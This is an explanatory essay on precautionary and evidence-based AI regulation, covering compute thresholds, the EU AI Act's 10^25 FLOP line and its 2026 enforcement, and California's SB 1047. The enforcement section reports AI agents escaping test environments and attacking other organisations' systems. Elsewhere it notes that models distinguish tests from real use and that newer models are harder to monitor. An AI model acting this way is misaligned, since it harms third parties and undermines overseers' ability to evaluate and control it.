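# Precautionary and Evidence-Based Regulation of AI: Compute Thresholds and Audits of Deployed Systems

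## What precaution and evidence mean in regulation

Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) can act on harm they expect or on harm they have seen. Acting on expected harm usually means setting duties in advance. European Union law, for example, places extra obligations on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computing to train. Acting on observed harm means examining systems already in use, such as software that employers use to screen job applicants. Regulators faced the same choice earlier with pesticides, medicines and nuclear power, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from environmental law.

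A regulator who acts on a forecast may restrict something that would have turned out safe (a false alarm), while one who waits for evidence may allow something dangerous (a missed harm). With the same information, a stricter rule produces more false alarms but fewer missed harms. Much of the debate over regulating new technology is therefore about which error people would rather risk.

### The precautionary principle

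The precautionary principle is the view that serious possible harm can justify protective action before scientists have proven the harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein traced the idea to German environmental policy of the mid-1970s and reported variations on it in at least fourteen international documents. The wordings differ a good deal, and people who disagree about the principle often have different wordings in mind.

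The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This rules out only one reason for delay, so a government that holds back because the threat is minor or the remedy is too expensive has not breached the principle.

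In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a considerably stronger version of the precautionary principle. The text appears in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), from the Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting. The participants called for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if some links of cause and effect remain unproven. They added that the "proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". This wording no longer requires the harm to be serious or irreversible, and it drops the condition about cost. The participants objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis favoured new products when the evidence was uncertain and left victims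 to prove what had injured them. They also required decisions to be open and democratic, and to consider the full range of alternatives, including no action.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) falls between these two versions. Officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and obtain a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. The principle comes into play only if that evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain to determine. Even then the right answer may be to do nothing, and the Commission treated the acceptable level of risk as a political judgement. If officials do act, the measure should be:

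- proportional to the level of protection they have chosen;
- non-discriminatory, so that comparable situations get comparable treatment;
- consistent with earlier measures in similar fields;
- the result of an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, including costs that are not economic;
- open to review as new scientific data arrive;
- capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

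Proportionality means that a ban should not be the automatic response, though the Commission accepted that it is sometimes the only possible one. The conditions on review and missing evidence make a precaution provisional. For these, the Commission drew on the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which requires a government that restricts trade on thin evidence to look for better evidence and review its measure within a reasonable time. The measure has no fixed end date, and how long it lasts depends on the progress of knowledge.

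The Commission was more guarded than the Wingspread group about shifting the burden of proof to producers. Countries that require approval before sale already do this, because they treat a product as dangerous until its maker has done the scientific work to show otherwise. Where no such approval is required, officials may shift the burden in a specific case, but the Commission declined to make this a general rule.

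### Sunstein's objection and the replies to it

Sunstein objects that the strong form gives no direction at all. In the cases that matter, every option, including inaction, creates some risk to health or the environment. A regulator who must avoid every unproven risk is therefore forbidden to regulate, to abstain, or to do anything in between. For example, the strong form counts against both releasing a new drug and holding it back until its maker proves it safe, because release exposes patients to possible side effects and delay leaves other patients with the disease that the drug would have treated.

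Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why so many people find the precautionary principle helpful. People mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, and they tend to believe that nature is benign. They fixate on dangers that come easily to mind, neglect how improbable those dangers are, and overlook the side effects of regulation. Because they miss some of the risks, the principle appears to give them guidance. If he is right, a precautionary regulator will tend to undercount false alarms, since these do harm mostly by preventing benefits.

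He still sees a case for early action. He accepts that a small chance of disaster can justify spending money, much as people buy insurance, and he points to a collection of case studies in which governments acted too slowly, including on asbestos and the synthetic hormone DES.

Another legal scholar, Noah Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form as a rule about who does the research. A firm that bears the burden of proof has to study its product's risks before anybody gets hurt. On his reading, the principle does not require eliminating all risk, and regulators can still weigh trade-offs. That describes an approval system reasonably well. It fits the Wingspread meeting less well, since in SEHN's account those responsible for an activity must "vouch for its harmlessness". Somebody must also still decide how much proof is enough, which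 means weighing the disadvantages of delay again.

*A Core Precautionary Principle*, a 2006 article by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, limits the principle to situations where it makes sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner took three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls: decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have possible outcomes they cannot accept. He added that the feared outcome must be realistic. When all these conditions hold, the principle favors caution over inaction and no longer leads to paralysis, but they will not often hold. For AI, the condition about gains is the difficult one, because opponents of restriction generally think the benefits at stake are large.

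Daniel Steel, in his 2015 book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, relied on proportionality, which he divided into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the standard a regulator uses to justify a precaution must not also rule that precaution out. If a faint suspicion of harm is enough to ban a product, a faint suspicion that the ban will do comparable harm is enough to block the ban, and the regulator needs a stricter standard of evidence or a different measure. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass. Steel in effect concedes Sunstein's point about risks on all sides and turns it into a test for proposed measures. Little of the Wingspread wording survives these exchanges, and what does survive is much like the European Commission's conditions.

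### When to act and what to look at

Disputes about AI regulation often merge the question of when a rule applies with the question of what it regulates. A rule can apply before anyone has evidence of harm or afterwards, and the regulator can examine a model, the company that makes it, or a particular use.

Thresholds and audits have come to represent opposite sides of this argument. A threshold is a limit, in numbers or in words, that triggers specific duties when a model or company crosses it. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A capability threshold is based on how a model performs in tests of dangerous ability. An audit is a structured check of a system or company against stated criteria by someone independent of its makers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,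 2026), the second edition of an assessment that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, defines audits more broadly, to include a firm's internal reviews.

Thresholds correspond only roughly to precaution, and audits only roughly to evidence. Audits can be forward-looking, as when an auditor checks a company's safety plan before the company has released anything. A threshold can rest on evidence, since a capability threshold has no effect until testers have measured that capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, mentions another possible measure, the number of users, which can be counted only once a product is in use. The report describes thresholds as often imperfect but necessary.

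| What the regulator looks at | Before evidence of harm | After evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Safety tests before release | Repair or withdrawal after an incident |
| The company | Audit of a safety plan | Investigation and fines |
| The use | Approval before sale for a risky use | Ban on a use that has injured people |

*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, combines the question of what to regulate with the question of when to act. It argues that risk management derived from the precautionary principle suits older forms of AI better than large language models, and that rules for specific applications would probably work better than general ones. But choosing to regulate applications doesn't determine when to act, because a rule for a specific application can be as precautionary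 as any other. By AEI's own account, the EU's AI Act sorts applications by the risk that lawmakers anticipate, and high-risk ones have to go through testing and approval before they reach the market.

A single system of rules can also act both before and after a product is released. AEI cites American drug regulation, where a company must test a medicine before approval, and surveillance, usually called post-market monitoring, continues after sale because nobody can foresee every effect. Rules also differ in what they govern. Process regulation covers how developers work, for example how they test and report, while substantive regulation covers what they may build or release.

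### What a test is worth

An invented example shows how timing, evidence and the two errors fit together. None of its numbers describes a real technology.

Suppose a new product has a 5% chance of causing harm, which would be a loss of 100 units. A full restriction prevents the harm but means a loss of 10 units in benefits. Doing nothing means an average loss of 5 units. If these are the only options, the regulator should do nothing, even though this misses a harm in one case out of twenty, while restriction would be a false alarm in the other nineteen.

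Now suppose a test that costs 1 shows, in time to act, whether the product is harmful. The regulator always runs the test but restricts the product only in the 5% of cases where it proves harmful. The expected cost is 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, less than a third of the cost of doing nothing.

Answers do not always come in time. Let q be the probability that this one does, and suppose that by the time a late answer arrives the whole harm has happened. The expected cost of testing becomes

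1 + 0.05 × [10q + 100(1 − q)] = 6 − 4.5q.

This is below 5 when q exceeds about 0.22. The test is therefore worth buying even if it will probably come too late, because it costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.

The test also has to be accurate. Suppose its result always arrives in time, but it misses one harmful product in five and wrongly flags one safe product in ten. The expected cost is then 3.35. If it misses half of the harmful products and still wrongly flags one safe product in ten, the expected cost rises to 4.7, which is barely better than having no test.

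The example so far has assumed that a late answer is worthless, meaning that the harm is irreversible. Suppose instead that the regulator can step in halfway, once the harm appears, when 50 in damage has been done and the restriction costs 10. Reversibility is the best argument for waiting because it lowers the average cost of waiting and reacting, here to 3. The test is then worth its price only if q exceeds 0.4.

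Severe irreversible harm has the opposite effect. The table keeps the probability at 5% and compares harm of 100 with harm of 1,000. The last row shows a provisional restriction, assuming its cost builds up evenly and the test result comes halfway through the period.

| Option | Expected cost if harm costs 100 | Expected cost if harm costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 50 |
| Restrict fully | 10 | 10 |
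| Test first, answer always in time | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Test first, even chance of an answer in time | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| Restrict at once, test, lift the restriction if safe | 6.25 | 6.25 |

With the larger harm, testing first is better than a full restriction only if q, the chance of a timely answer, exceeds about 0.83. If q is 0.5, the provisional restriction has the lowest expected loss, and it is roughly what the European Commission described.

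The faster a product changes and spreads, the smaller the chance (q) that a test result comes in time. A low q does not necessarily favor restriction, though people often argue that it does. In the original example, doing nothing is the best option when q is below 0.22, because its expected loss is 5, compared with 10 for full restriction. At a 5% probability of harm, full restriction beats doing nothing only when the harm exceeds 200. Speed weakens the case for testing first, and the choice between the remaining options then depends on the size and likelihood of the harm. For a new technology, that likelihood is usually unknown.

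### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for policymakers the evidence dilemma. Acting too early may entrench useless or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

They also explain why timely and accurate answers are scarce in AI. Capabilities improve from month to month, but major legislation typically takes years. Developers hold much of the relevant information, including their training data and test results, and keep a lot of it private. A firm that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Tests are also weak predictors of how models behave in use. In one study described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic.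 The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable models. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so a dangerous ability may go undetected before release.

The dilemma is sharper for risks that depend on future capabilities, because researchers have to work from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Bengio and colleagues judge that there is now robust evidence about harm from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities.

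In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind take a precautionary view of incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity. They argue that developers cannot wait to observe such harm before deciding how to prevent it. They still prioritize risks where they can foresee how the necessary capability might arise and defer more speculative ones, much as Gardiner requires outcomes to be realistic. But they are writing about a developer's own safety research, where a false alarm wastes some researchers' time. A legal restriction needs a stronger justification because, if the alarm is false, it can keep a useful product from everyone.

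Part of the disagreement is over what counts as evidence. Evidence-based policy means policy guided by systematic evidence, but in disputes about AI people often use the phrase to demand that costly rules meet a high standard of proof. Bommasani and colleagues reject the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. They note that evidence-based policy in medicine has often prioritised randomised trials. The science of testing AI is too immature for that, so they also accept modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and comparison with past technologies. This seems right, although a simulation can be wrong in ways that an injury report cannot. Evidence that a new model is dangerous may also not show that it makes matters worse. Showing that requires evidence of marginal risk, which is the risk a technology adds to what was already possible without it.

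Bommasani and colleagues also recommend rules meant to generate evidence: public disclosure by developers, evaluation by third parties and a system for reporting harm after release. In the terms of the worked example, such rules raise q or make the test more accurate, and they are less burdensome than a full restriction. Harm reports are most useful where small harms come before large ones. Bengio and colleagues found that several jurisdictions had begun to adopt such measures, but too recently for anyone to know how useful they are in practice.

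Four questions show how any rule for a new technology settles these matters. What triggered action: a forecast, a test result, a number fixed in advance or an injury? What evidence did the regulator have at that moment? Who had to produce it: the authorities, the company or the victims? Which harms did the rule catch, which did it miss, and what false alarms did it raise?

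## The European Union's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model (one able to do a wide range of tasks) carries systemic risk if training it took more computing than that. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission considers these risks to include cyberattacks, models that escape human control, the manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. The threshold is a precautionary measure, since lawmakers settled on the number in 2023, when these risks were mostly forecasts. It is also mild, because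 a developer whose model exceeds it must test, secure and report on the model but may still sell it.

### How Article 51 works

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with benchmarks and other technical tools. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, even if no one has measured them. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

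A provider, meaning the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it has done so. Developers should know before training ends that they will cross the threshold, because training a general-purpose model takes a lot of planning and they allocate the computing in advance. The law firm Pinsent Masons cites this reasoning from the Act's recitals.

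The provider can then contest the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the argument has to rest on what the model can do. The burden of proof therefore falls on the company, as the Wingspread participants wanted, but only for models above the threshold and only to avoid extra duties.

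Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, share information with developers who build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models have to meet only the copyright and summary requirements, unless the model carries systemic risk. Providers of any model with systemic risk must also evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

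### Estimating training compute

A common estimate of training compute needs only two figures, the number of parameters (the values that a model adjusts as it learns) and the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token in training. It does about two, a multiplication and an addition, to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the model.

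A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is below the EU's line. The same model would cross it after about 24 trillion tokens. A model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, takes

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

almost four times the threshold. The Austrian regulator RTR gives the same figure for Meta's Llama 3 405B, an openly available model, according to the German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

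One Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Around 1,000 of them would need a year to reach 10^25 operations, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at their rated speed.

The estimate covers only the main training run, or pre-training. The Act's recitals also count the computing used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model before release. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would leave fine-tuning out. They found that it usually took about 1% of the compute of pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of, while other companies often fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Adding 14% to the 70-billion-parameter model brings its total to only 7.2 × 10^24, so including fine-tuning matters mainly for models already near the threshold. It would matter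 more if developers shifted a larger share of their computing to the later stages of training.

Companies that modify somebody else's model can become providers too. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the main indication of this under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so few modifiers are likely to reach it.

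### From a reporting line to a presumption of risk

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no compute threshold. It regulated AI by use, with strict duties for software that screens job applicants and almost none for a spam filter. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because thousands of different applications can run on one model. Risto Uuk recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026) that his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, pointed out this gap in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The European Parliament proposed separate tiers for such models in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on the final structure that December.

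By then the United States already had a compute threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It was the first to be put into practice, according to the law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Companies had to tell the government about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but several state laws have since used the 10^26 threshold.

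| Training compute | Rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23, with biological sequence data | Executive Order 14110 | Reports to the US government |
| Above 10^23, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | EU guidelines, 2025 | The model counts as general-purpose, so the basic duties apply |
| Above 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk and the additional duties |
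| Above 10^26 | Executive Order 14110 | Reports to the US government |

The US threshold for general models was ten times as high as the EU's and triggered lighter duties. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year at the time, so a factor of ten was roughly 20 months of growth.

The 2026 US order on frontier models lets an official choose which models it covers. The official can include a model trained with little compute that turns out to be dangerous and leave out a large one that seems harmless. But developers planning a training run can less easily predict whether the order will apply, and outsiders have less to check the decision against. The EU has some of this flexibility, since the Commission can designate models below its compute threshold, but the threshold applies by default.

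### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as an initial filter for identifying which models deserve a closer look. They want regulators to decide on safeguards based on the results of that closer look.

Compute suits this purpose mainly because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas capability tests and user counts come later. It is also easy to calculate, and a cloud provider could confirm the figure without revealing how the model works. Because large training runs are expensive, the duties fall on companies that can afford them and mostly spare universities and small firms. The threshold is also fairly hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay below it will usually end up with a less capable model.

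The link between compute and ability rests on scaling laws, the measured relationships between the resources used in training and the errors a model makes. More compute, along with more data and parameters, reduces those errors fairly smoothly, but practical abilities improve less predictably. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored almost zero on simple arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Even if they are right, such scoring is often appropriate, since an attack on a computer system, for example, either works or doesn't. If developers cannot foresee which abilities a larger model will have, regulators have a reason to require tests of the largest models before anyone has found a specific danger.

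Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They regard measured capabilities and direct estimates of risk as better guides, but too slow and difficult to use as a first filter. They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, provided regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. This is close to the provisional restriction in the European Commission's account of precaution. Stephen Casper and co-authors have also defended thresholds.

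Sara Hooker, as head of the research group Cohere For AI, argued in 2024 that compute is too weak a proxy even for this. Cohere's primer *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her case against inferring capability from compute and risk from capability. Cleaner data, better model designs and improvements after pre-training all raise capability without a matching increase in compute. Risk also depends on things that compute does not measure, such as what the data contained, where people use the model and how well its makers trained it to be safe. The primer contrasts compute thresholds with those in other fields, such as the threshold for low birth weight, where researchers have established a clear relationship between the measurement and the harm.

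Its evidence includes cases where small models beat large ones. For example, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. This is a weaker argument against compute thresholds than it looks, because the compute estimate depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. Training a small model on a lot of text may take as much compute as training a large one on little. The examples do show that size can be a badly misleading guide to performance. Cohere also had an interest in the outcome, because its own models are among the successful small ones.

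The two sides disagree more about how much harm a false alarm does than about the facts. If crossing the threshold leads only to testing and reporting, a regulator can tolerate a fair number of harmless models above it. Hooker's objection gets stronger as the duties get heavier. It also applies fully to missed harms, because a dangerous model below the threshold may get no special scrutiny.

### Efficiency, distillation and small systems

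Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Estimates cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* put the gain from better algorithms at the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. At a round three times a year, a capability that first required 10^25 FLOP would need

10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

three years later. That is within reach of about 40 A100 chips running for a year at full speed. At the slower rate the figure is about 6.3 × 10^23. In either case the later model would still count as general-purpose in the EU, but the presumption of systemic risk would no longer apply to it.

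Defenders of thresholds answer that the first model to reach a capability will usually still be a large one, so regulators and developers will have some time to study the danger and prepare defences before smaller models catch up. That time helps more with some dangers than with others. A software vulnerability may be repaired within three years, but a recipe for a weapon will still work. For dangers that last, this argument supports lowering the threshold over time or designating smaller models individually.

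Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when it runs. A developer can let a finished model reason at greater length, search for information or use other software, and Cohere lists such methods among the ways to raise capability without a larger training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the upper end, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like an unenhanced one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator who wanted to cover every model that performs like an unenhanced 10^25 FLOP model would therefore need a threshold of 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

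The compute used to run a model would make a poor trigger for regulation because it depends on how customers use the model and is known only after release. Evaluators can instead test a model with the tools and reasoning time that users will give it. This works well for models already above the training-compute threshold, but it doesn't help with models below it.

Distillation raises a related problem, because a small model trained on the outputs of a large one picks up part of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The Act's recitals partly address this by counting the computing used to generate synthetic data. The Commission's guidelines also treat a smaller variant as general-purpose if the larger model it came from was general-purpose. Distillation needs a capable model to start from, and that model's provider will often be under the stricter duties already. But an outside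 company can collect answers from a rival's public service, and its own computing may then stay far below 10^25. In that case, the EU depends on the Commission to notice the copy and designate it.

Some harmful systems need little compute, such as image generators that undress people in photographs and specialised biology tools. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biology models. Heim and Koessler rely on other laws to cover most small systems, and they argue that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. From 2 December 2026, for example, the EU bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown, however much compute they used. The compute threshold is defensible as one part of a larger system, to the extent that the other parts work.

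### How many models exceed the line

In July 2024, Cohere objected that probably no existing model met the thresholds then in law. Critics now make the opposite objection, that the EU's threshold covers too many models.

Published counts of models above 10^25 FLOP differ widely. In April 2026 Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, reported 12 notable models. A month later, its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reported more than 30. Both articles credit Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a public database of models. The lower figure may cover only models that Epoch classes as notable, since growth in a single month is unlikely to explain the difference. Neither count is exact, because developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute and outsiders have to estimate it.

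The same secrecy is a problem for the AI Office. Companies that rent out computing could in principle verify a developer's figures, as Heim and Koessler say, but the EU relies largely on what providers declare. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check those declarations, including on compute.

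The number of covered models is likely to keep rising. Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, expects hundreds to exceed the threshold in the next few years, according to the Taiwanese news report *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準* from 聯合新聞網. He doubts that anyone knows yet how the AI Office will supervise them all. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain study that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

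The Commission is legally required to update the threshold when necessary. Under a recital in the EU AI Act, the threshold should be adjusted for better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and supplemented with benchmarks and other indicators of capability. In October 2025 the Commission's research arm, the Joint Research Centre, published six related reports. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists among their subjects compute thresholds, the use of safety benchmarks, ways to identify high-impact capabilities, and a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk.

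It is not obvious whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. A given ability takes less compute each year, which favours lowering it. But the largest training runs are growing fourfold a year, or 64-fold in three years, so a threshold that once covered only the leading models would come to cover many ordinary ones unless it were raised. The choice depends on whether the threshold is meant to mark the frontier or a fixed level of danger. The Commission's original justification, which Cohere quotes, refers to both. The Commission reasoned that the threshold approximated the compute used for the most advanced models of the time, and that nobody yet understood those models' capabilities well enough to rule out systemic risk.

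At least some companies or their representatives want a higher threshold. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for an early increase to 10^26 because the current threshold covers less capable models than lawmakers intended. The 405-billion-parameter model in the example above would then fall below the threshold. Experience with models of that class may justify the increase, since Heim and Koessler accept that regulators should raise a threshold if the models it covers turn out to pose little risk. But raising it only for convenience would make the efficiency problem worse.

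Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to one. No decision to change the threshold appears to have followed by December 2026.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can restrict a model or remove it from the EU market.

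It began with requests for information, which often precede a formal investigation. Mondaq, a legal news site, dates the first to 29 August. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports only that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, posted on LinkedIn that weekend and that the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, so some may have gone out earlier. More than 30 companies received requests. One set of questions concerned safety and security, including the use of outside evaluators and monitoring of models after release. Another went to companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training content.

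Virkkunen later identified OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies as recipients, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed over the summer that AI agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about these incidents. It asked how many there had been, which models were involved and which cases had affected Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Uuk's November newsletter says the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices since, and about reports that newer models are technically harder to monitor.

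The reporting duty worked only in part. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that developers did not always know what their own agents were doing. A rule that relies on developers for evidence is weak in such cases. Still, the threshold had established in advance which companies had to answer the Commission's questions, so officials could ask them without first proving harm in Europe.

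The threshold did not prevent the incidents. The best-known one, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, came in mid-July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The agents were also still in testing, and the Act exempts some research activity. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. They also said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI before the end of the year, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

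The etailment article *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing a report by the German technology site Heise, also describes plans for secure environments where the Commission could test the most advanced models itself. It would then depend less on developers for evidence, provided it can find the staff to run the tests.

### The postponed duties on high-risk uses

While the Commission was gaining its powers over model providers, lawmakers postponed the Act's strict requirements for AI systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring. The requirements were due to apply in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, attributes the postponement to delays in producing the technical standards that companies need in order to comply, and in setting up the national authorities and procedures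 for checking compliance.

The EU has ended up enforcing duties based largely on forecasts about the most advanced models before it enforces duties on uses such as hiring, where people can already observe the effects. This order results from what enforcement requires, not from the strength of the evidence. The frontier duties need one central office to supervise a small number of companies, while the duties on uses need standards and authorities across the Union.

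The delay may also have permanent effects. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), written before lawmakers adopted the change, cites critics who pointed out that the rules are not retroactive. A system that reaches the market before the new date has to comply only if its makers later change it significantly, or from the end of 2030 if it is meant for use by public authorities. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gave the example of hiring software, which could stay outside the law indefinitely if launched before December 2027.

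## California's SB 1047 and the dispute over evidence

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of very large AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Like the EU's AI Act, the bill used training compute to trigger duties aimed at harms that nobody had yet observed. Beyond testing and reporting, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Opponents said such a strict law needed better evidence, and researchers began to argue about how much evidence regulators need before they act.

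### What the bill would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated both compute figures every year, but the dollar amounts could rise only with inflation.

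The two conditions for a new model coincide when 10^18 operations cost $1:

10^26 operations × $1 per 10^18 operations = $100 million.

If the price of computing fell by half, a model would need 2 × 10^26 operations to meet the cost threshold. Cheaper computing would have raised the effective compute threshold, even as better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. The agency could not have corrected this by lowering the compute figure, because the law would still not have covered models below the cost threshold.

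Developers of covered models would have had duties at three stages:

- Before training, they had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy under their control, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe their tests and the conditions for a shutdown, and they had to publish it with sensitive details removed.
- Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.
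- From 2026, they had to hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. They also had to send the state's attorney general an annual statement of compliance and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included casualties or damage on that scale from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted.

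The attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model whose compute cost $100 million, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million, in addition to damages. The attorney general would have had to show a violation, such as a failure to take reasonable care, so a disaster alone would not have made a developer liable. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

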